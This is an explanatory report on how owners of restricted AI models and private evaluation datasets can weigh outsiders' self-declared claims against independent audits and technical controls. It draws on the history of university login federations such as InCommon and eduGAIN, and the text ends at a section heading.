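# Self-declared and verified trust in sharing AI models and evaluation data

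## What has to be trusted when access is shared

An organisation that lets outsiders use something valuable has to decide which of their claims to believe. It can accept what applicants say about themselves, have someone independent check it, or build the system so that less depends on anyone's honesty. Universities have faced this choice for more than twenty years, because they accept one another's logins for journals, databases and computing services. AI developers now face it too, because they want some outsiders to examine their models and test material but do not want to give everyone access.

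Suppose a university researcher asks a developer for access to a model withheld from general release, and for the private test set the developer uses to measure that model's skill at cyberattacks. She wants to check whether the published score is right.

The model is a frontier model, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines as a general-purpose system no more than a year behind the state of the art. Its weights are the numbers learned in training, and anyone with a copy can run and alter the model without the developer's involvement. Developers do restrict access to such models. In June 2026, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 customers whom the Trump administration had approved, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). The test set is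 an evaluation dataset, made up of the questions, answers and scoring rules used to measure what a model can do or how safely it behaves. If a model is trained on those questions, its score overstates its ability, a fault known as contamination.

### Four questions for the developer

Before replying to a request for access, the developer needs to know who the requester is, whether her institution vouches for her, whether the security around her is adequate, and what she will do with the access. Answering one of these questions does little to answer the others, though the word "trusted" makes them easy to confuse.

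Authentication confirms identity. InCommon (2017), the federation that links the logins of American universities, distinguishes it from authorization, the decision about what an authenticated person may do. The researcher's university can confirm that she has logged in with an account it issued, but that is less than vouching for her project. According to InCommon, a university's message may convey only that an anonymous member of its community has logged in. That is enough for reading a licensed journal, but the developer can't tell from it whether anyone at the university has heard of the project or would answer for it.

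Security depends on whoever runs the machines, which may be the central computing office, a department, or a researcher using her own laptop. A university can vouch for a researcher's honesty even if her server is insecure because it hasn't been updated in a year.

Her identity, institutional backing and security are facts on the day she applies, so evidence about them exists and a determined developer could look for it. The developer can't check her future use of the access in the same way. Her past work supports a guess, but she may change her mind or lose her account to someone with other plans. For more assurance than a guess, the developer has to monitor the use or limit what the access allows.

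Even a well-resourced company with a working login system can lack the fact about its users that an access decision depends on. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that complying meant disabling both models for all customers. Presumably the company could not sort its users by nationality in time. The order gave it 90 minutes, according to a Russian news report, the-geek.ru's *Claude Fable 5 возвращается*.

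It also matters who judges the answers. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) warns that AI companies are likely to favour outside collaborators who they believe will support their market interests, and suggests that a body with several kinds of stakeholder mediate researchers' access. This could affect our researcher, who hopes to test the developer's own published score.

### Five kinds of evidence

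The evidence she can offer ranges from an unverified statement to controls that work regardless of what she has said. The table ranks the types of evidence by strength and lists the cost of each and how hard it is to cheat.

| Evidence | Who bears the cost | What a liar must do to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Private promise to the developer | Almost nobody at first; the developer bears the loss if it is false | Write a false sentence that only the developer will read |
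| Published self-declaration | The institution, which writes and updates it; each partner, which has to read and judge it | Publish the falsehood and hope that nobody who knows better objects |
| Attestation with penalties | The institution, which takes on legal risk; the developer or a regulator, which has to enforce it | Sign falsely and escape detection, or outlast the enforcement |
| Independent verification | Whoever pays the checker, and the staff who supply the evidence | Mislead someone who examines evidence beyond the claimant's word |
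| Technical enforcement | Usually the owner, who builds and runs the control | Break the control, or do harm in a way that it does not cover |

The promise, the published declaration and the attestation all rest on the claimant's own word. The claimant risks more by lying in each than in the one before, but how much more depends on the chance of being caught. An attestation with a heavy penalty and no prospect of a check is close to a private promise. InCommon relied heavily on this kind of evidence in 2017. Its members signed a legally binding agreement to follow common practices, but the operator itself verified little more than each organisation's identity and key contacts. Members asserted most of the rest.

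Self-declaration is still cheap and fast. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, compare ways of deciding how tightly to restrict an AI system. They find that self-classification by developers is fast but lacks independent verification, while thresholds set in law are authoritative but slow and coarse. Where a mistake would do little harm, verifying a declaration may not be worth the cost.

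Independent verification varies in strictness, and its weaker forms still depend heavily on self-declaration. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels for audits of frontier developers. At the lowest, which typically takes a few weeks, auditors test the model through an interface, read some internal documents and accept the company's written statements largely at face value, so they cannot catch deliberate concealment of any kind. At the second level, auditors spend months and draw mainly on direct evidence, so a developer could deceive them only by keeping the problem out of the areas they sample. The third level involves several years of access to everything, and cheating would require compromised monitoring equipment or collusion among several parties. The fourth aims to catch active deception by a well-funded opponent, but Brundage and colleagues considered it infeasible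 as of January 2026.

Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, start at $300,000 to $600,000 for an audit at the lowest level, which covers one particular AI system. The second level might cost a million dollars or more, and the upper two several million a year, because these audits also cover the company's wider practices. A check on one university laboratory's storage should cost far less, but the price would probably still rise as the checker relied less on the university's word. Brundage and colleagues note that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks as systems change, so a developer that relies on last year's audit of a university relies partly on the university's word that nothing important has changed since.

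Technical enforcement requires the least trust in the applicant. If the developer's system makes it impossible to export the weights, her promise not to export them hardly matters. But technical controls cover only the acts their designers anticipated, and only within the system. For example, a researcher who is allowed to read a model's answers can copy them into a notebook and take them elsewhere.

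### Access that ends and copies that stay

How much evidence the developer needs depends on what it would share with the researcher. It could let her use the model through an interface, where she sends text and the developer's machines run the model and return text. It could send her a copy of the weights or the dataset. Or it could keep both and let her run tests on them, so that she receives only the results.

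An owner can revoke use through an interface because each use requires a new request to the owner's machines, which the owner can refuse. According to Toh and Jain, after release a host can monitor usage, limit its rate, detect anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and withdraw the model. Once someone downloads the weights, the developer loses all of these abilities for that copy. Anthropic switched off two models within hours of the June order, and began to restore Fable 5 on 1 July after the government lifted the restrictions, as the-geek.ru reported. If customers had held the weights, the company could only have asked them to delete the files and relied on their self-declarations that they had done so.

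*Beyond the Binary* (2026) concludes that legal protections offer little practical security once weights are public, citing the alleged military use of Meta's downloadable models, which Meta's licence terms prohibited. A developer that sends a copy to one named university is better placed because it at least knows whom to sue. *Beyond the Binary* therefore suggests restricted downloads for credentialed researchers when a model exceeds safety thresholds but has clear scientific value. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* adds that giving weights only to researchers whose work requires them would reduce the risk of leaks. Both measures reduce the number of copies in circulation, but the developer still cannot recall a copy it has shared.

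A copied dataset has the same defect, and the damage is harder to see. A leaked question looks unchanged, and a model trained on it just scores higher.

Revoking access does not take back what the user has already learned or saved, and it helps only if the owner notices the misuse. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) observes that a host can track users and their activity, whereas misuse of downloaded models is difficult to trace. With interface access, a developer can therefore grant limited use on modest evidence, monitor it closely, and extend it as the user builds a record. The developer needs all the evidence before transferring a copy. A researcher's credentials might reasonably be enough for interface access but not for a copy.

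Less has to be trusted when the material being tested stays with its owner. *Structured access* (2022) describes two ways for outsiders to study a model's inner workings. In one, the researcher uploads an analysis tool, and the developer runs it on the model and returns the results. In the other, approved researchers get deeper access and agree not to share anything that would help someone reproduce the model. The first keeps the weights out of researchers' reach, while the second relies on them to keep their promise, and a developer could easily offer either under the same name.

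The problem becomes harder if the researcher has secret test questions of her own. Sending them through an ordinary interface puts them on the developer's machines, so she has to trust the developer with them. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, describe each side as having a set of things it wants to keep private and a set of things it needs from the other. If what the evaluator needs overlaps with what the model's owner wants to keep private, there is a privacy problem. If what the owner needs also overlaps with what the evaluator wants to keep private, the problem is mutual. The evaluator needs assurances as well as data because, as Bucknall and colleagues point out, an owner could swap the model version between the test and the public release.

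Hardware can relieve part of the conflict. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, describe a trial in which Anthropic supplied a model and the UK AI Safety Institute supplied biology questions. Both went into a secure enclave, an isolated part of a computer that keeps its contents from outsiders. The enclave issued certificates showing that it had run only code both sides had approved, and the evaluation took under two hours. Anthropic could read the evaluation code but not the questions. The trial used a public dataset and GPT-2, a small model that had long been public, so it tested the procedure without putting any secrets at risk. Beers and Toner expect that fitting the largest models into an enclave will take significant engineering work. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that Google and Amazon both sell enclave technology,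 but that their services for renting out models, Vertex AI and Bedrock, don't offer enclave-protected use of a model through their interfaces.

### Publishing a claim and checking it

In some arrangements, participants publish their practices and each partner decides whether to rely on them. This is called trust through transparency, a phrase from the university federations. Publishing a practice often makes it possible to check. If a university makes a promise to a developer in a private email, only the developer can test it, but if the university publishes the promise, its own staff, rivals and reporters can test it too.

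OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly promised to give outside safety researchers "employee level" access. When the company announced its pilot programme in November 2026, Huo (2026), in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, reported that the programme appeared much more restrictive. Altman's public statement gave Huo a standard to compare the programme with, but a reporter still had to make the comparison. If every partner assumes that another has read a published document, a false claim in it can go unchallenged for as long as one made in private.

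Brundage and colleagues also treat public disclosure as the baseline for audits, since an auditor needs meaningful claims to examine. They deny that disclosure alone can support well-founded trust in frontier developers, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. The same holds for a university laboratory, since a full public account of how it guards a set of weights would also help a thief.

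Checking what an institution has declared does not show whether it has left anything out. For states that want to verify one another's use of AI chips, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes confirming that declared uses are as described from establishing that no undeclared uses exist. The same distinction applies to a single laboratory. An auditor may find that every statement about the university's central storage is accurate while a copy of the test set sits on a laptop that no document mentions.

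The developer that received the researcher's letter therefore has to match the evidence it requires to what it is about to share. How far can owners rely on organisations' statements about themselves when granting access to restricted frontier models, model weights and evaluation datasets, and when do they need an independent check or a technical control instead?

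## How federated login works and what it proves

The developer first needs to know who the researcher is. With federated login, she logs in with her university account, and the university sends the developer a signed message about her. The university checks her identity, issues her password and finds out when she changes jobs, so the developer and the other organisations whose systems she uses don't have to.

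The university is the identity provider, the organisation that authenticates a user and vouches for her. The developer's website is the service provider, the system that relies on that authentication. The university vouches for the user in a message called an assertion. Organisations that accept one another's logins under shared rules form an identity federation. Eduroam, the wireless network that lets academics get online when they visit other universities, divides the work in the same way. The home institution authenticates the visitor, and the host network decides whether to give her access. *Report on Trust and Identity Services, Enabling Communities and Incubator* (Kremers, Sidorova and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of about 1.55 billion international eduroam logins in 2025.

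### One login, step by step

Suppose the developer runs a website where approved outsiders can test the restricted model, and that the website and the university belong to the same federation. Under SAML (Security Assertion Markup Language), the login standard on which university federations grew up, her visit goes like this:

1. She opens the developer's site, which has no current session for her, and picks her university from a list.
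2. The site redirects her browser to the university's login page, along with a request that contains the site's identifier and a reference number.
3. The university's system looks the site up in the federation's records and asks her for a password and perhaps a second factor, such as a security key. The developer never receives either.
4. The university's system writes an assertion about her, signs it with the university's private key and gives it to her browser, which passes it to the developer's site.
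5. The site checks the signature with the university's public key, which it has from the federation's records. It also checks the assertion's audience, its expiry time and the reference number.
6. If everything matches, the site applies the developer's own rules to decide what she may do.

Real assertions are long and hard to read. A simplified one might contain the following:

| Part | Content | Use to the developer's site |
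|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The researcher's university | Shows which public key to use |
| Audience | The developer's evaluation site | The site rejects assertions meant for anyone else |
| In reply to | Request 7F31 | Ties the assertion to a login that the site started |
| Issued and expires | 10:00 and 10:05 on the same day | The site rejects late arrivals |
| Login method | Password and second factor | Shows how strong this login was |
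| Attributes | Identifier, name, e-mail address, "staff" | The site compares them with the developer's list of approved people |
| Signature | A long number | Reveals any change to the lines above |

The signature makes it safe to send the assertion through the researcher's own browser. Only the holder of the university's private key can produce a signature that matches its public key, and any later change to the text invalidates the signature, so she can't change "student" to "professor". The audience line prevents the operator of another website she has logged in to from forwarding her assertion to the developer and logging in as her.

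The assertion expires quickly because it only has to stay valid until the developer's site accepts it. The site then opens its own session, which may last for hours. If the university closes a user's account at noon, a session that began at ten can stay open until the site ends it.

The university decides which attributes to send and can leave out her name. Federations have tried to get universities to send more as a matter of routine, through a category of services called Research and Scholarship. A university that supports the category sends a lasting identifier, a name and an e-mail address to every service in it, without negotiating each case. At the end of 2025, Kremers and colleagues found that 2,125 of the 6,202 identity providers in eduGAIN, the network that links national federations, supported the category. They still count getting attributes released among the biggest barriers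 services face. A developer that wants to know its users by name might have to approach many universities one at a time.

### The registry behind the signatures

A signature check is reliable only if the public key the developer uses really belongs to the university, because anyone can generate a pair of keys and claim to be one. The federation therefore publishes metadata, a registry of its members and their keys. InCommon, which calls this its Trust Registry, says an entry lists the organisation responsible for a login system or service, the federation that registered it, its digital certificate, the technical details needed to connect to it and any certifications it holds. The operator signs the registry so that members can detect tampering.

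InCommon's operator gives members a registry of one another's keys but takes no part in their logins. This keeps the operator from becoming a bottleneck, but it also means the operator doesn't see when a login goes wrong. The registry is an obvious target, since an attacker who added a false key to it could pose as any university listed there.

A university normally registers with its own country's federation. eduGAIN collects the metadata of these national federations, checks that it meets the technical requirements, combines it and distributes the signed result. GÉANT, the association of European research networks, operates the service and reports in *eduGAIN* that it has run since April 2011. At the end of 2025, it linked 83 federations with 3,906 service providers and 6,202 identity providers, by Kremers and colleagues' count. Exchanging keys separately between each service and each identity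 provider would require some 24 million arrangements.

InCommon's participation agreement binds only its own members, so when an American service accepts a login from an Italian university through eduGAIN, it relies on the Italian federation to have registered that university properly. Each federation in eduGAIN has to publish a statement of how it registers its members, and operators trust one another on the basis of these statements and eduGAIN's constitution. Although cryptography protects every message, the service's trust in the university therefore depends partly on federations being transparent about how they register members.

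Metadata also has an expiry date, so members must fetch fresh copies. When they do, they get any new keys and stop accepting those the federation has removed. According to eduGAIN's public list of federations, for example, North Macedonia's federation created a set of metadata on 30 October 2025 that was due to expire eight days later.

### SAML, OpenID Connect and OpenID Federation

SAML dates from the early 2000s and suits people logging in through a web browser. OpenID Connect, which appeared in 2014, is an identity layer on top of OAuth 2.0, a standard for giving an application limited access to someone's account. Biometric Update's *OpenID Connect spec family adopted as international standards* reports that nine OpenID Connect specifications have since become international standards.

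In the usual OpenID Connect login, the browser carries only a short single-use code. The developer's site sends this code directly to the university's server and receives an ID token. Like a SAML assertion, the token contains an issuer, an audience, an expiry time and facts about the user, all covered by a signature. OpenID Connect is easier to build into phone apps and other software, but it gives the developer much the same evidence about the researcher.

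The two standards can also work together through a proxy that accepts one and issues the other. GÉANT runs such a platform, and Kremers and colleagues report that MyAccessID, a login service built on it for research infrastructures, had almost 19,000 registered users. A service behind the proxy has only one connection to maintain, but it has to trust the proxy to have checked the university's assertion correctly, because it receives only the proxy's signature.

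OpenID Connect by itself has no equivalent of the federation's registry, so a service typically registers with each identity provider. *OpenID Federation 1.1* (Hedberg, Jones and colleagues, 2026) fills this gap by letting two organisations establish trust through a trust anchor, a third party that both already accept. In a university federation, the trust anchor would usually be the federation's operator.

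Suppose the university receives a login request from the developer's site and has never dealt with it before. It collects four signed statements:

- the site's statement about itself
- the developer's statement about the site
- the operator's statement about the developer
- the operator's statement about itself

Each statement contains an issuer, a subject, an expiry time and the subject's public keys. The university starts with the operator's key, which it obtained earlier by a separate, secure route. It uses that key to verify the statement about the developer, which contains the developer's keys. It uses those to verify the statement about the site, which contains the site's keys, and uses the site's keys to verify what the site has published about itself. If every signature matches, the university has a complete trust chain and knows that the site belongs to the federation. The operator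 can attach rules to its statements, such as a list of permitted signature methods or a limit on the number of intermediaries in a chain.

Membership alone is weak evidence, so the standard adds trust marks, which are signed statements that a member meets a particular set of requirements. The owner of a trust mark can authorise others to issue it. Hedberg and colleagues compare this to vehicle inspection, where a government sets the rules and commercial garages examine the cars.

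A mark is only as trustworthy as its issuer, and the standard requires the recipient to establish trust in the issuer before validating the mark. The federation can list the issuers it accepts for each type of mark. It can also leave the list empty, which allows anyone to issue that mark, or let members sign marks for themselves. The developer could therefore receive a cryptographically valid mark that the university had issued to itself, which would still be a self-declaration.

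Trust marks can also outlast the facts behind them. In the specification's examples, a statement about a member lasts a day or a week, while a mark for security incident response lasts a year. Other marks need not expire. The specification recommends that issuers of such marks offer a way to check whether a mark is still valid, but this only helps if the issuer has noticed that the facts changed.

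Work on the standard began in 2016 with a challenge to bring eduGAIN's model to OpenID Connect (Musings on Digital Identity, *The Journey to OpenID Federation 1.0 is Complete*, 2026), but version 1.0 became final only in February 2026. Version 1.1 followed in May with no new functions. Implementers met in Amsterdam in February to test nine implementations with one another, and the OpenID Foundation, which publishes the standard, judged it ready for real use. eduGAIN was more cautious and began with a pilot in July 2025. By the end of that year, 12 of its member federations had joined, and six of those had registered their own trust anchors. For now, a developer that wants to accept university logins from many countries would mostly encounter SAML.

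### Logins for software

The researcher's test program may run overnight on a university computer, with nobody there to type a password. The usual solution has been an API key, a secret string that the developer issues once and the program sends with every request. Anyone who copies the key can use it from another machine until somebody revokes it. Research code often ends up in shared folders and public repositories, and those copies can include the key.

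Workload identity federation lets a running program, or workload, log in without a stored key. The computing platform that runs the program acts as its identity provider. The developer decides once which platform to trust and which of its programs to accept. When the program starts, the platform gives it a signed token that identifies it and expires within minutes or hours. The program sends this token to the developer, whose system checks the signature against the platform's public keys and returns a second short-lived token with limited permissions. A thief who copies either token has little time to use it.

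SPIFFE, a widely used framework for this purpose, requires the platform to check properties of the program before issuing a credential. In *AI Identity*, a survey of identity standards for AI agents, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) rate it as the most mature option for authenticating software. They also note that it can confirm that a trusted process is running but can't predict what the process will do next. If the researcher makes a mistake in her test script, or someone tampers with the instructions it reads, the developer still receives a valid token.

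AI agents strain these arrangements further. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that SAML doesn't work for agents because it assumes a human is using a browser. OAuth 2.0 can handle one step of delegation, in which the researcher authorises an agent to act for her. If that agent then starts other agents, no deployed standard lets the developer verify the whole chain of permissions back to her. According to industry figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, which are probably rough, only 21.9% of organisations give agents their own identities, and 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which make it hard to tell who did what.

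### How sure the university is of the person

So far the developer knows that the university has vouched for an account. The developer may also want to know about identity assurance, which covers how carefully the university established whose account it is and how hard it would be for someone else to log in to it.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets the rules for federal agencies in its publication SP 800-63, which many others use as a reference. NIST (2025) released the fourth revision in July 2025 after almost four years of work and nearly 6,000 comments. It grades three things separately, each from one to three:

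- **Identity assurance level (IAL)** covers identity proofing, the check that a real person stands behind a claimed identity. At the top level, the applicant appears in person before a trained agent.
- **Authentication assurance level (AAL)** covers the strength of the login. Level two requires two factors, and level three requires a device that resists phishing and does not let its key be copied.
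- **Federation assurance level (FAL)** covers the protection of the assertion on its way to the service. At level three, the user also proves directly to the service that she holds a key or device of her own.

The separation goes back to the previous revision. NIST's *Change Log* gives the example of strong pseudonymous authentication, in which a service can be confident that the same person has returned even though it doesn't know her name. The reverse can also happen, as when a university examines the researcher's passport on her first day but then protects her account with a weak password.

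Universities outside the United States can't easily apply American rules about identity documents, but they can use the REFEDS Assurance Framework (RAF). REFEDS is the body in which research and education federations agree on common standards. Version 2.0 of the framework (REFEDS, 2023) separates the uniqueness of the user's identifier, the confidence in her identity when she received the account, and the quality of attributes such as her affiliation. Identity assurance can be low, medium or high. Another claim, "local-enterprise", covers accounts that the institution considers good enough for its own internal systems.

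In version 1.0 of the framework, REFEDS gave a self-asserted identity with a verified e-mail address as an example of low assurance, so an account at that level may belong to someone whose name nobody has checked. Ziegler (2022), in *REFEDS Assurance Framework*, illustrated medium assurance with credentials sent by post and high assurance with a face-to-face check.

High assurance under RAF also differs slightly from NIST's second identity level, though the essential checks are similar. In an interview that InCommon published, one specialist explained that RAF is less prescriptive because it has to work across countries. RAF also lets a principal investigator, the head of a research project, vouch that a claimed identity exists if the investigator has passed an identity check. That suits an international laboratory, but NIST would ask for documents instead.

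A university sends these values in the assertion's eduPersonAssurance attribute. According to guidance by Albert Wu of Internet2, the American university network that runs InCommon, the university should send every value that applies, so an account that qualifies as medium also carries the value for low. The university reports the strength of the login separately, using one REFEDS profile for single-factor authentication and another for multi-factor. The service can request the multi-factor profile and turn away anyone whose assertion lacks it.

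| What the developer wants to know | NIST's measure | Signal from a university |
|---|---|---|
| How well did the university check who she is? | IAL | RAF identity value: low, medium, high or local-enterprise |
| How strong was this login? | AAL | REFEDS single-factor or multi-factor profile |
| How current is her affiliation? | None of the three levels | RAF value for affiliation no more than a month out of date |
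| How well protected is the assertion? | FAL | No RAF value; it depends on the login protocol and its set-up |

RAF groups the values into two profiles, Cappuccino for moderate risks and Espresso for higher ones. According to GÉANT's *What is RAF*, Cappuccino combines a unique identifier, medium identity assurance and an affiliation no more than a month out of date. Espresso raises identity assurance to high and works best with multi-factor login. A developer that opened a restricted model to university accounts would presumably want Espresso.

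All of these values come from the university. The signature proves that the university claimed high assurance for this account, but the developer can't see whether anyone looked at a passport. Unless someone has audited the university's identity checks, the assurance value is self-declared, even though the message is signed.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) relies on these signals. In 2021 it began moving users of eRA Commons, its online system for managing grants, to multi-factor login. Researchers can use their university account if the university belongs to InCommon and sends the REFEDS multi-factor signal. Otherwise they can use Login.gov, the federal government's login service. The NIH also asks universities to release the Research and Scholarship attributes and, for services that need it, to report identity assurance in RAF's terms. Relying on universities' reports saves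 the NIH from inspecting hundreds of login systems, but if a university wrongly reports a second factor, the NIH's systems will let the user in. Logging in also doesn't determine which data a user may see, and controlled genetic data requires a separate approval.

Kremers and colleagues report that the access platform under development for EuroHPC, the European Union's supercomputing programme, validates users' passports and requires multi-factor login. The shared login layer applies these checks to everyone, including users from outside universities, so a computing centre depends less on how carefully each home institution enrolled its staff. An AI developer could likewise rely on the university to confirm affiliation and check identity itself.

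### When the vouching fails

The researcher could give a colleague her password and approve the second-factor prompt on her phone when he logs in. The university would then issue a correctly signed assertion about the wrong person. Under InCommon's stated trust model, identity providers trust their users not to share passwords and other secrets. Shared accounts were also part of the case of UK Biobank, a large British health database. A second factor protects much better against a thief who has only the password than against deliberate sharing, although a thief who steals the cookie that keeps the researcher logged in may not need to authenticate at all.

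The university's signature and assurance values won't reveal that a researcher is sharing her account. The developer is more likely to notice, because it can see how the account is used. It would have reason to call her if the account logged in from two continents within an hour, or was suddenly used to look at material unrelated to her project.

Under both RAF profiles, the affiliation may be up to a month out of date, so a researcher who left on the first of the month could still appear as staff for most of it without the university breaking any promise. This hardly matters for a journal subscription, but it matters more if she has joined a competitor of the developer and can still download test questions.

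Even an up-to-date affiliation describes her job but not her project. If she moves to another team in the same department, her assertion stays the same. The developer therefore needs its own list of approved people, with end dates, and a contact at the university who will report when someone should be removed.

Theft of a signing key is the most serious of these failures because the thief doesn't need to log in to anyone's account. With the university's private key, he can sign assertions about any of its users and include a claim that they used a second factor. Every login check that depends on the signature will succeed.

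This happened outside the university world in 2023, when a hacking group that Microsoft linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge login tokens and read e-mail at about 25 organisations, including US government departments. The key belonged to the system for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's validation software let the forged tokens pass as genuine for organisations' accounts too. The State Department discovered the intrusion through unusual activity in its mail logs.

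A federation can respond to such a theft by removing the key from its metadata, but services keep accepting the key until they fetch the new version. A service that waited for North Macedonia's metadata to expire could have accepted a stolen key for up to eight more days, though most services should refresh far more often. The federation also has to learn of the theft first, and the State Department's experience suggests that the first sign may come from the service under attack.

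### What the developer knows after the login

When the researcher's assertion passes every check, the developer knows that her university vouched for this account to this site a few minutes ago, unless someone stole the university's signing key. This is useful because it gives the developer an institution to contact and, if the university sends a lasting identifier, an account to block.

It has much less information about the university's security. The specification by Hedberg and colleagues treats confidence in an organisation's security, reliability and integrity as largely beyond its scope, and states that this confidence usually comes from past performance, certifications or transparent practices. University federations are still collecting even basic evidence of this kind, and a member's assertions are just as valid without it. At the end of 2025, Kremers and colleagues found a security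 contact for about 45% of the login systems and services in eduGAIN. About 35% had adopted Sirtfi, a framework under which organisations declare that they can respond to security incidents together.

Of the 83 federations, 81 had a security contact. If the developer found a stolen account at a university that listed none, it could try the national federation instead, though that would take longer.

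The assertion would look the same if the researcher meant to sell the test questions, so the developer still has to judge her purpose and watch her conduct separately. The university's security is harder to judge from outside, so the federations first had each member write a description of how it ran its accounts and let the other members read it.

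## Published practices, audits and minimum rules in university federations

From 2004, when the American federation InCommon began, every member had to answer a set of questions about its login systems and publish the answers online. InCommon called these answers the Participant Operational Practices, or POP. Other members could read them and decide how far to rely on the member that wrote them. In 2012 InCommon added optional independent audits, which almost no university took up. In 2018 it dropped the POP and made every member accept a short list of common duties.

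Much the same group of organisations has therefore tried reading one another's published practices, paying for audits and agreeing on minimum rules. Their experience gives a developer some idea of how much each method can show about the security of a university it has never dealt with, and how much work it takes.

### What a university published about itself

Grinnell College's *InCommon Federation*, dated 1 November 2017, is one of these filings. InCommon used a template to ask the college who could get an account, which office approved it, whether passwords were ever sent over the network unencrypted, and whether an old user's identifier could be reassigned. It also asked which of the college's own systems relied on the same accounts. Members that ran services for others had to describe what they did with users' personal data, who could see it and whom they would notify after a breach.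 Grinnell answered each of these last questions by saying it was not currently a service provider.

Some of the answers would have helped a partner. The human resources office approved staff accounts and the registrar approved student accounts. Students kept their identifiers permanently, but a former staff member's identifier could go to another person as soon as someone asked for an unused one. A service that stored permissions under that identifier might have given the new holder access to everything the previous holder could see, so a partner who read the answers carefully would have known to delete old permissions promptly.

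Other answers left a lot unclear. InCommon asked members that might send unencrypted passwords to name someone who could discuss the risk. Grinnell named "a member of the Network Services team", which doesn't show whether the college sent any such passwords. It also reported that it had no single sign-on system, although it listed Shibboleth, a widely used single sign-on program, among its software. There may have been a simple explanation, but a partner would have had to call the college's service desk to find out.

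InCommon also asked how far others could rely on the college's statements about its users. Grinnell ticked all three boxes, for access to licensed databases, for purchases, and for personal information such as student loan status. According to the template's notes, this answer indicates how confident the member itself is.

InCommon required members to answer the questions but let them run their accounts as they liked, so no member could fail. The notes mention a campus that issued its logins through the student bookstore, and they strongly discourage sending unencrypted passwords but don't forbid it. A university with careless practices met its obligation by describing them honestly, and each partner was responsible for reading the description and raising any objections.

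### Two million pairs

That can work in a small group. A developer with six partner universities could read six POPs in a day and telephone about anything odd. InCommon outgrew this. Barton, Bieber and colleagues (2018), in *Baseline Expectations for Trust in Federation*, counted roughly 950 member organisations, which ran 500 identity providers and more than 4,000 services. If the operator of every service had to make up its mind about every identity provider, the number of decisions would be

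500 × 4,000 = 2,000,000.

This is an upper limit, because most colleges have no use for most services and a single POP could cover all of an organisation's systems. But even a member that read each of the other 949 POPs once, at half an hour each, would need about 475 hours, or twelve working weeks, and would have to start again as the other members changed their practices. Doubling both the number of identity providers and the number of services would quadruple the number of pairs.

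InCommon's figures for its own size vary. Its October 2018 plan for moving members to the new rules lists only 756 organisations but 522 identity providers and 4,379 services, which would make almost 2.3 million pairs of provider and service (InCommon, 2018). The plan calls the old approach "trust-through-transparency".

Barton and colleagues complain that a POP took a long time to write, that members used various non-standard formats, and that only a human could read the result. A service's software can instantly check the signature on an assertion, but it can't read through several hundred web pages to find out whether a college reuses identifiers. Some members had lost patience by October 2015, when an Internet2 conference included a session called "POP Killers Anonymous".

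Neither this paper nor InCommon's later reports estimate how many POPs members read, or record whether any member turned a partner away because of one. Given the numbers involved, most services presumably accepted most universities without reading their POPs. If so, they relied on membership alone, and the POPs mattered mainly to the few partners with a particular reason to worry.

### Bronze, Silver and no customers

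The InCommon Assurance Program, launched in February 2012, was meant to provide stronger evidence. It took five years and thousands of hours to prepare, according to InCommon's closing report (2019). The main impetus was a US government announcement that agencies such as the NIH and the National Science Foundation would have to accept outside logins certified to NIST's assurance levels. Universities wanted their researchers to be able to use those agencies' systems.

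The programme offered two certificates, Bronze and Silver. Under InCommon's *Identity Assurance Assessment Framework*, a university could earn one by passing a thorough assessment by a qualified independent party, and a service could then choose to accept only certified universities. The requirements appear in InCommon's *Identity Assurance Profiles* (2013):

| | Bronze | Silver |
|---|---|---|
| What the service learns | The same person is probably logging in each time | That person is also, with reasonable confidence, the one named in the record |
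| Identity check | None required | Photo ID in person, ID and account numbers checked against outside records, or a comparable check from when the university hired or enrolled her |
| Password | A targeted attacker has less than 1 chance in 1,024 of guessing it during its life | A stricter limit on guessing |
| Registration records | None required | Kept for 7.5 years after the login expires |
| Servers | No specific rules on upkeep | Rules on software maintenance, network security, physical security and reliability |

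For both certificates, a university had to notify InCommon of significant changes, normally thirty days ahead, and report breaches that might affect its compliance. At least every three years, it had to declare that it still complied. Much of the assurance after an assessment therefore still depended on the university's own statements.

Bronze soon moved closer to self-declaration. The federal programme wanted universities to adopt it quickly and asked InCommon to cut whatever requirements it could. InCommon's *General Questions* explains that, as a result, from version 1.2 a university could sign a "Representation of Conformance" instead of undergoing a Bronze audit. This attestation was backed by a legal addendum to the university's contract. The same document states that no service yet required Bronze.

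Only seven campuses applied for Bronze or Silver in InCommon, a federation that had about 500 identity providers by 2018. InCommon's closing report counts six applicants for Bronze and one for Silver, but lists seven campuses with Bronze, including Virginia Tech, which it marks "Bronze/Silver". The figures agree if the count puts Virginia Tech under Silver only.

No certified campus ever completed a live transaction with a federal service, though tests took place. InCommon says this was because federal agencies offered no services that required a certified login and universities found the internal audit and documentation too burdensome. Each problem made the other worse, since universities waited for agencies to require certification and agencies waited for enough universities to have it. A university that got certified anyway had to do all the audit and documentation work up front and gained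 little beyond a way to show that it managed accounts well.

This is weak evidence about audits themselves. No certified logins were in real use, so InCommon could not compare them with ordinary ones, and nobody learned whether the audited campuses were safer. The record also doesn't show whether universities would have accepted the burden if a service they badly wanted had required certification. An AI developer with a restricted model is in a stronger position than InCommon was, because it can require a certificate for access from the first day.

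The programme ended after NIST revised its standard and the federal government redesigned its own programme in a way that InCommon judged unworkable for universities. In September 2019 the General Services Administration, the agency in charge, terminated its agreement with InCommon. All seven campuses had withdrawn by May 2021. The part that remained useful was InCommon's multi-factor profile, which REFEDS took over and the NIH now uses.

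### A minimum for everyone

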